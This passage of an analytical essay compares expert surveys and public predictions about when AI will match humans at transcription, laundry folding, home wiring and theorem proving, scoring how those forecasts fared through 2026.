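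Moore repeated the survey at the same series of workshops every six years. He kept the twelve statements and added others, which brought the total to thirty by 2015. Two of the original statements concern human-level performance. One says that speech recognition is as accurate as the average individual human transcriber. The other says that someone can talk to a machine on the phone for more than ten minutes "without realising it isn't human". Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, put the five surveys together:

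| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| "Never", average over the twelve statements | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| Transcription: median date | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Transcription: "never" | 9% | 19% | 19% | 4% | 0% |
| Phone call: median date | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Phone call: "never" | 30% | 34% | 36% | 5% | 0% |
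| Years between the two medians | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

Of the milestones in these surveys, the phone call is the closest to general intelligence. It resembles the Turing test but is easier to pass, because nobody has told the caller to look out for a machine.

In 1997 speech researchers expected human-level transcription in 2020 and conversation by phone 30 years later, in 2050. By 2009 their forecast for transcription had moved to 2035, which was 26 years away rather than 23, while their forecast for phone conversation was still 2050. By 2021 they expected both in 2030. Moore and Marxer suggest that Apple's Siri and deep learning raised confidence in 2015, and that language models made phone conversation seem nearer in 2021.

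Conversation may not have caught up as completely as the table suggests. Every median is a multiple of five, because respondents tend to give round years. If half of them expected transcription in 2028 and the phone call in 2032, they might have written 2030 for both. The last survey also had only 21 respondents, so each person made up about 5% of the sample.

The phone call also does not strictly depend on transcription, because a machine that mishears a word can ask the caller to repeat it, while one transcribing a recording cannot. Either milestone could therefore come first, and the respondents who put conversation decades later presumably doubted that a machine could respond appropriately.

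*Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, a 2016 paper by Moore and Marxer with the same main title, also lists the earliest and latest answers. For human-level transcription, the answers given in 1997 ranged from that year to 3001. Moore's first report gave averages, which such late answers distort. About 74 people named a year for transcription, so a single answer of 3001 raised the average by some 13 years. The average was 2046 and the median was 2020.

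Some of the thirty statements concern methods, and the answers may help explain why the predicted dates moved later. In 2003, 47% of respondents thought that n-grams, which are counts of word sequences such as IBM's trigrams, would never completely disappear from most speech recognizers, and 41% thought the same of hidden Markov models. By 2021, no respondents thought so about either method. Researchers who expect current methods to last will probably predict a milestone's date from how fast those methods are improving, and in the 2000s they were improving slowly.

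Respondents may also have answered out of habit. In each of the first two surveys, the most common dates were about ten years ahead. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

These researchers also expect speech research to continue long after machines match the average transcriber. For another of the twelve statements, "No more need for speech research", more than half of the respondents in each of the first four surveys answered "never". In 2021 the median answer was 2100, seventy years after the median for human-level transcription. The statement covers speech synthesis and much else, so it is not a forecast of perfect transcription, but the answers are consistent with the view that the last few percent of errors will take longer to eliminate than all the others.

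### Machine-learning researchers on laundry, wiring and theorems

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed machine-learning researchers about a much wider range of tasks. In 2016, 352 people who had published at two leading conferences replied, 21% of those contacted. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), put many of the same questions to 296 researchers, most of them in autumn 2019. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, and again in 2023 with 2,778 people from six conferences and journals. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers offered $50 in a pilot were more likely to reply than those offered nothing, so the team offered the money to everyone.

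The appendix to the 2023 survey gives the full wording of each task:

- Transcription: match a typical person at writing down what speakers with various accents say against background noise.
- Laundry: fold it "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".
- Home wiring: "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home", given a one-sentence description and whatever information a human electrician would get.
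- Publishable theorems: "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and also choose which theorems to prove.
- Famous problems: solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, with no further human input.

The HLMI question is about machines that outperform human workers at every task, except those in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption".

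The published dates are not medians of what people wrote down. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2060. The survey team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through each person's three points, so that F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the milestone arrives by year t. It then averaged the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

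The aggregate forecast is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. If three researchers give a milestone chances of 90%, 45% and 15% by 2030, the average is 50% and the forecast is 2030, though none of the three gave it a 50% chance by then. The method cannot represent the view that a milestone may never arrive, because a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually. Moore's respondents could express that view with an X.

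The table shows aggregate forecasts only. Decimals are fractions of a year, so 2025.8 is the autumn of 2025.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 2022.1 | 2025.8 | by 2033 |
| Transcription | 2024.3 | 2025.0 | by 2033 |
| Home wiring | – | – | 2040 |
| Publishable theorems | 2059.8 | 2041.8 | 2045 |
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Famous unsolved problems | – | – | 2050 |

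The 2019 figure for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is not quite comparable with the others, because Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

Respondents expected laundry before transcription in 2016, but the order had reversed by 2019. It also reversed when Zhang and colleagues combined the answers by taking the median of the numbers that define each person's curve. They had changed the question, however. In 2016 a task counted once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, but in 2019 somebody had to have done it and made it public. That change could explain why laundry moved later, but it could explain the reversal only if respondents thought companies would be slower to build a laundry robot than a transcriber once both were feasible, which is possible. Only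 30 people answered the laundry question in 2016 and 36 in 2019, and the change in their forecasts was not statistically significant.

Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave almost the same date for high-level machine intelligence as those surveyed in 2016. Those surveyed in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, gave a date 13 years earlier. Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less between 2022 and 2023. Among respondents who named years for given probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast for transcription came 2.7 years closer. The forecast for laundry came 0.7 years closer, give or take about four years, and the one for publishable theorems did not change. So a year of striking progress in language models made researchers expect transcription sooner but had no clear effect on their forecasts for housework or research mathematics.

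In 2023, researchers expected a machine to be able to wire a house five years before one could prove publishable theorems, the reverse of the order Moravec's paradox suggests. They may have thought of wiring as a routine trade and mathematics as creative work, the same ranking that Brooks criticized early AI researchers for making. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems decades before the researchers expected.

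The HLMI date is also hard to reconcile with the others. A machine that does every task better than human workers would be a better mathematician than any person, yet the forecast for HLMI is three years earlier than the one for solving a famous unsolved problem. This order could still be right, since the best mathematicians have failed at such problems for decades and a slightly better one might fail too. A simpler explanation is that respondents do not work out their HLMI date from the tasks it would include. In the 2019 survey, people who expected HLMI early were no more likely than others to expect the individual milestones early.

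No task on the AI Impacts list covers housekeeping as a whole. Apart from laundry and wiring, the closest is assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, which researchers surveyed in 2016 expected in 8.4 years. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues added another single job with printed instructions, in which a robot had to assemble an IKEA chair faster than the median person. The aggregate forecast for that task was 2027.

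### Years or probabilities, tasks or occupations

Half of the respondents in these surveys received a list of probabilities and filled in the years. The other half received a list of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and filled in the probabilities. People answer the two forms differently, even though they are logically equivalent. Someone who gives a milestone a 25% chance within 20 years and a 60% chance within 50 implies a 50% chance after about 41 years. If asked directly when the chance reaches 50%, the same person may well say 20 years.

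In the 2023 survey, people who filled in years expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 17 years, and people who filled in probabilities expected it in 34. The form of the question had the same effect in 2016 and 2019. For 2019, the regression implies that filling in years made the forecasts about 43% shorter, although the text of the study gives 57%. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight, and the well-known date of 2047 combines the answers to both.

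If the form shifted every milestone by the same proportion, it wouldn't affect the order. But it does affect the order of laundry and transcription, as the raw answers that Zhang and colleagues reproduce make clear. These are medians of what respondents actually wrote:

| | Laundry | Transcription |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, years until an even chance | 5.5 | 10 |
| 2016, chance within ten years | 55% | 70% |
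| 2019, years until an even chance | 10 | 5 |
| 2019, chance within ten years | 80% | 80% |

In 2016, respondents asked for years expected laundry folding before transcription, while those asked for probabilities thought transcription was more likely within a decade. Each cell in the top two rows summarizes the answers of 14 to 17 people. On that year's averaged curves, both milestones reach a 75% chance in late 2030. So the well-known forecast that laundry folding would come before transcription was never a firm opinion. With either form of the question, respondents in 2016 expected publishable theorems much later, with an even chance after 50 years and a 5% chance within ten.

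A second difference in wording, between all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations, has an even larger effect. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the dates should be close:

| Even chance of | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |

The two groups nearly agree at low probabilities. In 2023, the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The gap widens at higher probabilities.

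Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. If their tentative explanation is right, and only "occupations" made people picture physical work, the gap would be a rough measure of how much longer researchers expect machines to need for such work. But the two sets of questions differ in other ways as well:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
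- Before the question about occupations, respondents had dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem more difficult.
- Some people may have answered when employers would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to consider only what is feasible.

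The jobs that respondents named are evidence against the explanation based on physical work. Computer and mathematical occupations got the most answers, with 91, followed by scientists with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, managers with 49, and arts, entertainment and sports with 39. Some of these groups include physical jobs, such as surgeon, athlete and dancer, but builders, cleaners and repairers were not in the top five. If respondents had put full automation in the next century because they were thinking of jobs like plumbing, more of them would presumably have named those jobs.

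AI researchers seem to think their own job is especially hard to automate. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave an even chance that surgery would be automated by 2053, but for AI research, those educated in Europe put the date 80 years away and those educated in North America almost 124. In the 2023 survey, respondents who answered in years put the date for AI research about 22 years earlier than in the previous survey. People may understand the difficulties of their own job better than those of others, or they may just find it hard to imagine being replaced.

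AI Impacts could ask one random group of researchers when AI will be able to do every task that a person can do at a computer, and another group when it will be able to do every task, including physical ones. If the rest of the questionnaire were identical, the difference between the two groups' dates would show how much delay researchers expect from physical work.

### Surveys about the home

In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2023) asked 65 AI experts from Britain and Japan how far machines could take over 17 household and care tasks. On average, the experts estimated that within ten years automation could save 39% of the time spent on each task. The figure was highest for grocery shopping, at 59%, and lowest for physical childcare, at 21%.

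A 39% saving in time would not require a household robot, because separate gadgets and services could provide it. Ordering groceries online already saves a trip to the shop, and a robot vacuum saves sweeping, but neither can clear a table. If ten gadgets each saved 39% of the time on one chore, the household would still have to do the other 61%, which probably includes the stairs and the unusual objects. The estimates do suggest that experts see large differences between domestic tasks, which a single date for "housework" would hide.

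The answers also varied with the experts' backgrounds. Japanese men were notably pessimistic, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues relate to the unequal division of housework in Japan. Someone who seldom cleans may not know which parts of cleaning are repetitive. In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the regional difference went the other way: respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those educated in North America expected it in 74. So Asian researchers are not consistently more optimistic or more pessimistic about machines.

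Since 2015, Moore's speech surveys have also included the statement that conversation with "autonomous social agents (such as robots)" is commonplace in the home. The median date respondents gave for this was 2035 in the first such survey and 2032 in the second, and nobody answered "never" in either. A smart speaker that converses well would nearly satisfy the statement, so these dates concern robots' speech rather than their physical skills.

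### Dates as evidence of difficulty

A large gap between two milestones is good evidence of what researchers believe if it remains when the question is reworded. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove publishable theorems decades after it could handle both laundry and transcription, whichever version of the survey they filled in. But this belief was not stable, since the forecast date for theorems moved 18 years closer over the next three years. A two-year gap between milestones, with about 30 people answering about each, is weak evidence even of what researchers believe.

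The 2023 survey had about 250 answers per task, which reduces the random error to roughly a third of what it was with 30. The larger sample doesn't reduce errors that respondents share. For example, if all 250 have seen the same impressive video of a robot folding shirts, and none has tried to make a robot fold a duvet cover, their average forecast will be precise but may be far too early.

Each respondent in 2023 estimated dates for four of 39 tasks. If AI Impacts assigned these at random, only about 20 of the 2,778 respondents gave dates for both laundry and transcription. The ranking therefore comes mostly from comparing one group's dates for laundry with another group's dates for transcription, and nobody had to say which would come first. It would be better to ask respondents for the probability that a machine folds laundry as well as a shop worker before it transcribes noisy speech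 as well as a typical person, because each respondent would then apply the same general optimism or pessimism to both tasks.

The order of the milestones also depends partly on the level of human performance the survey team chose for each task. A machine has to match a typical person at transcription and a shop employee at folding, but for theorems it must do what only a small number of mathematicians can. Respondents would surely have given an earlier date for proving the theorems in a school textbook, and a later one for folding as well as the best hotel laundry.

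The dates also depend on whether a survey asks specialists or generalists. In 2015 the median speech researcher expected human-level transcription in 2030. A year later, the median machine-learning researcher who named a year said 2026, and the difference was similar in the next pair of surveys. The wording may explain part of this, since Moore's survey of speech researchers compares the machine with a human transcriber and the other compares it with a typical human. But specialists may also know of obstacles that outsiders overlook. If so, a survey in which speech researchers date transcription and roboticists date housework would be better informed about each, but harder to turn into a ranking, because researchers in one field might be more pessimistic than those in the other.

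A date can also be late because people don't want a technology, even if it isn't hard to build. Another of Moore's statements is that people normally book flights by talking to a machine over the phone. The median date slipped from 2007 in the first survey to 2032 in the fourth, and the share answering "never" rose from 5% to 41%. Respondents explained that passengers preferred to book on the web; speech recognition had not become worse. Surveys that ask when household robots will be common could likewise produce later dates if families decide they would rather pay a cleaner.

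The AI Impacts survey asks when each milestone will be feasible, but the dates respondents give depend on how much money and effort they expect each field to attract. A survey could separate difficulty from expected investment by fixing the effort, for example by asking how long 1,000 researchers with a stated budget would need to reach each milestone.

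## How dated predictions turned out

On 1 October 1997 Bill Gates said that within ten years "we will have perfected speech recognition", well enough for speech to become a standard part of the interface alongside the keyboard and mouse (quoted in Schreiber, *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition*). Windows Vista came with speech recognition in January 2007, so Microsoft met the deadline in a narrow sense. But in a public demonstration the summer before, the software turned "Dear Mom" into "Dear Aunt" and could not delete the mistake. The best recognizers had recently been getting about 15% of words wrong on telephone conversations. People began routinely speaking to devices only after Apple launched Siri in 2011, and then mostly for short requests.

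Gates was more careful about robots. His 2007 Scientific American essay, *A Robot in Every Home*, compared robotics with the personal computer business of the 1970s but set no date for a household robot. It did repeat two forecasts by others. South Korea's government hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013, which did not happen. A Japanese trade association expected annual sales of personal robots to pass $50 billion by 2025. By Rivière and Denain's figures, sales of floor-cleaning and lawn-mowing robots have reached about a fifth of that.

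The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by 2009 people would create most text by dictation and commonly use telephones that translate conversations live. Translated calls came about fifteen years late, when Samsung built them into its phones in January 2024. The dictation prediction is harder to score. By 2009 a patient user with a good microphone could dictate a letter, but most people still typed, partly because typing is quiet and easy to correct.

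Moravec's timetable is the most useful of the old forecasts because it puts chores and reasoning on the same timeline. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected robots roughly as capable as lizards by 2010, which would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Mouse-like robots that learn from experience would follow in 2020, and monkey-like robots that rehearse tasks in simulation would follow in 2030. Robots that reason like people would arrive in 2040, when he expected computers to reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate of the brain's computing power.

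The hardware came early, since a single H100 chip, on sale since 2022, is in that range. The abilities came in a different order than predicted, with machines solving famous mathematical problems before any robot could do all the chores on the list for 2010. Robots vacuum well, but in February 2026 Epoch AI still rated them as having significant limits at taking out the trash, even in the laboratory.

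### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judged that they had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, brought the list up to date in August 2026. These are the entries closest to housework:

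| Prediction | Date set in 2018 | Brooks's view in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can get around just about any US home, laboratory demonstration | Not before 2026 | Nobody has shown one |
| The same, as an expensive product | Not before 2030 | Doubtful, for lack of a demonstration |
| The same, as an affordable product | Not before 2035 | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | Correct, called early |
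| Robot that carries a package from the van to inside the front door, in regular use | Not before 2028 | Correct, called early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |

Most of these predictions can be wrong only if something happens earlier than predicted. A prediction that nobody will sell a certain robot before 2028 is correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks now thinks robotic help for the elderly is much further away than 2028 and says he was far too optimistic, but the prediction still counts in his favour. His record is therefore good evidence that robots arrive later than their promoters say, but much weaker evidence that he can predict when they will arrive.

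Brooks's score also depends on definitions. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. Waymo's customers already do this, with nobody at the wheel. Brooks still counts the prediction as undecided, because remote staff can tell a confused car what to do and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. He allowed remote help when judging another prediction, about services in 50 cities, but this didn't change the verdict. The stricter standard matches the definition of a general-purpose household robot, so 1X's NEO would not count while it relied on remote operators, however well it did the housework.

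Brooks complained in August that the "homes" in humanoid robot videos were film sets with wide walkways and no people. Figure's trial a month later used 30 real homes, which addressed part of this complaint. It did not test stairs or narrow gaps between furniture, so the demonstration that Brooks described in 2018 has still not been done. In his newest prediction, he expects the dexterity of robots in regular use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. This prediction is riskier because one good robot hand on the market before then would prove him wrong.

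### Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave probabilities, so their forecasts can be tested more precisely. Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts for the survey's 32 narrow tasks in February 2023. The researchers had predicted when a laboratory could do each task within a year if it tried. Outsiders cannot see that, so Levermore counted the tasks somebody had publicly done by then and compared the total with the forecasts for a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey. He judged that machines had done 10 of the 32, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

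For each task he had three median forecasts, the years until a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. He used the highest probability whose date had passed, and 10% if none had. For laundry the dates were 2, 5.5 and 10 years, so the forecast was 50%. For transcription they were 5, 10 and 20 years, so it was 10%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, where fᵢ is the forecast for task i, and oᵢ is 1 if somebody did the task and 0 if nobody did:

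Brier score = [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (f₃₂ − o₃₂)²] / 32

Levermore counted transcription as done, which adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the sum, and laundry as not done, which adds (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. Expecting transcription too late therefore hurt the researchers' score more than expecting laundry too early. Their score over all 32 tasks was 0.21. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

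The first version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives a score of 0.19. Levermore changed his verdicts on two tasks after a reader objected in the comments. He stopped counting StarCraft as achieved, because DeepMind's program had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. He added explaining the moves in a computer game, because ChatGPT could do it, so the total stayed at ten achieved tasks. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, since a 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 either way. The other task had a forecast of 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over the 32 tasks, this raised the unrounded score from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

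The researchers' score of 0.21 was barely better than the 0.215 they would have got by giving every task their average forecast of 29%. Varying their forecasts by task therefore added almost nothing, at least after Levermore's rounding. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, got 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But that shuffle did worse than average. The average over all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts is about 0.27, and roughly one in nine does at least as well as the researchers did.

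Lengthening or shortening every forecast by a factor of 1.5 worsens the score, so the researchers were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. Some of their forecasts were too early and others too late, and these errors partly cancelled. Levermore judges that text generation and coding advanced faster than the researchers expected, while robotics and game playing advanced more slowly.

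Readers disputed the verdict on transcription. One had planned to count it as not done because of Beaver's article about human parity. Levermore replied that the survey asked for a typical person's accuracy, not the best transcriber's. Another reader tried Whisper on accented speech with background noise and thought a typical person would do better. The verdict is better supported now, because the best recognizers make far fewer errors than Whisper.

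The laundry verdict has a different weakness, which is that part of the delay Levermore measured may reflect what the leading laboratories chose to work on. He thought that if they had attempted four of the unmet tasks a year earlier, they would have had a 40 to 50% chance of managing two of them. The four were laundry, Angry Birds, a set of Atari games, and playing Go after little practice.

### The Riemann hypothesis

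In 2023, researchers predicted that solving a famous open mathematical problem would take 27 years, but it took three. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth formula.

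Alpöge credits both himself and Claude in an account that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He says he had seen how to combine two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, and that he steered Claude towards the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

He gives one example. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis that uses polynomials instead of whole numbers. One of those proofs depends on an expression having a repeated zero at one point, which can be checked by differentiating the expression. Nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so Alpöge and Claude imitated the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √X lifts for primes up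 to X, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved. Claude was therefore doing more than working out the details of his plan.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, in a statement that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces. They used two independent tools to compare the theorem in Alpöge's code with the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several checkers. Two of those checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false argument.

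Researchers had used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. In July, Alpöge had used another Claude model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes as decades old.

The survey question required a solution with no further human input, and Alpöge's steering arguably breaks that condition. A weaker result from August comes closer to meeting it. Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and instead produced a new partial result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis describes. It tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies of itself do the checking. The people in charge did little more than tell it to keep going, according to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest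 Problem in Math*. Even on the strictest reading of that condition, the 2050 forecast looks far too late.

Forecasts made shortly before the proof was announced were no better. The median date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before it. Some people did expect a proof this soon, including Matt Schwartz, who bet $200 at even odds in December 2024 that one would exist by the end of 2026, and won. But if a leading mathematician can be off by more than twenty years five weeks before the event, a median date for household robots should have wide error bars in both directions.

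### The order of eight milestones

Some respondents in 2016 were asked how likely each task was to be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026. Their median answers were 70% for transcription, 55% for laundry and 5% for publishable theorems. If transcription and theorems count as feasible and laundry does not, the squared errors are 0.09, 0.30 and 0.90, which average 0.43. Answering 50% every time would have given a lower average, 0.25. However, three tasks are a tiny sample, and theorems account for most of the total error.

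Dates can also be wrong while their order is right. A simple test of the order takes several milestones, forms every possible pair, and counts how often the one that researchers expected first did come first. Here are eight from the survey, with the median number of years until an even chance:

| Milestone | Forecast, years after 2016 | First done |
|---|---|---|
| Poker at World Series level | 3 | 2019 (the program Pluribus) |
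| Folding laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 | Not yet |
| High-school essay that earns high marks | 7 | 2023 (GPT-4) |
| Simple Python programs | 10 | 2021 (Codex) |
| Transcription like a typical person | 10 | 2022 (Whisper) |
| Assembling any LEGO set | 10 | Not yet |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | 2025 (DeepSeek) |
| Theorems for top journals | 50 | 2026 |

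In 2023, Levermore judged that AI had reached the poker, Python and transcription milestones. He marked the essay milestone as not met, but wrote in a later comment on *Scoring forecasts* that GPT-4 probably met the standard. The Putnam milestone counts as met because a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. The laundry milestone is still open because no developer has shown a robot folding mixed clothing as fast as a shop employee.

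Eight milestones make 28 pairs. Researchers forecast ten years each for Python, transcription and LEGO, so three pairs are tied. The order of laundry and LEGO is still unknown. The order of the other 24 pairs is known, because either both milestones have dates or only one has happened. Researchers ordered 15 of those 24 correctly (63%), compared with about half for guessing.

Most of the researchers' errors involve the robot tasks. They correctly ordered 12 of 14 pairs among the six milestones that need no robot, and both errors came from expecting the essay before Python and transcription. Of the ten pairs that include laundry or LEGO, they got three right. Moving those two tasks to the end of the researchers' order, as Moravec's paradox suggests, would have made all ten correct.

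Several verdicts are open to dispute, so it is worth changing them one at a time:

| Change | Pairs right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| Laundry counts as done in early 2026, at a slower speed | 17 of 25 | 68% |
| Transcription does not count as done | 14 of 23 | 61% |
| Python does not count, because the model had seen similar code in training | 14 of 23 | 61% |
| Theorems do not count, because people helped | 15 of 22 | 68% |
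| Angry Birds joins the list (forecast 4 years, still not done) | 16 of 30 | 53% |

The result depends more on the choice of milestones than on any single verdict. Adding one game, Angry Birds, brings the result close to chance, though Levermore thought machines had not beaten people at it mostly because no laboratory had seriously tried. The pairs are also not independent, since five of the nine errors come from laundry.

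Using all 32 tasks avoids having to choose among them. According to Levermore's verdicts of February 2023, machines had done 10 of the tasks but not the other 22, which gives 220 pairs of one done and one not. Leaving out ties, researchers predicted the right order for 105 of 162 pairs, or 65%. So they knew something about the order, but not enough to tell which of two closely ranked tasks, such as laundry and transcription, would come first.

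### Measures of general ability

Progress in proving theorems may not carry over to other intellectual work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

The evaluation group METR tests a broader set of tasks, though still mostly software work. It times skilled people on the tasks, runs a model on the same ones, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's range for the second figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few were left that could show where it would fail.

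In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR tested public models on new, harder tasks and found that they had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. It estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. If that pace continued, a model would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a working year, about 2,000 hours, by autumn 2028.

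In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts such extrapolations. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI completes in real research are much shorter than METR's chart suggests, and the gap has been growing. Naam attributes the gap to the tests, which favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and marked the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. General intelligence, even in the sense that leaves out physical work, had therefore not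 arrived when the Riemann hypothesis was settled. AI can evidently do some of the hardest intellectual work before it can do an ordinary research job.

### Prediction markets and forecasting sites

The median Metaculus forecast for when somebody will develop a reliable, general household robot has stood at mid-2032. That is two years after the earliest date Brooks gives for an expensive robot that merely finds its way around a home.

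The site has two well-known questions about general AI, and only one requires physical work. The question on "weakly general" AI requires a conversation test, a language test, a mathematics exam and a video game, all of which a program can do without a body. The stricter question also requires the system to assemble a detailed model car from its printed instructions, given suitable robotic hardware. An AI that could do every office job but could not fit small plastic parts together would not meet the stricter criteria. The date for the stricter question is therefore partly a forecast about dexterity, so comparing it with the household robot date does not compare intellectual work with housework. The difference between the dates for the two AI questions also reflects more than dexterity, because the stricter question includes harder intellectual tests.

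Forecasts seem to be more accurate over short periods and for narrow measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that median forecasts of scores on AI research benchmarks, made about a year ahead, were mostly accurate. A single piece of news can sharply change longer-term forecasts. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, another famous open problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on real-money prediction markets. A convincing video of a robot cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen might change the forecast date for household robots just as abruptly.
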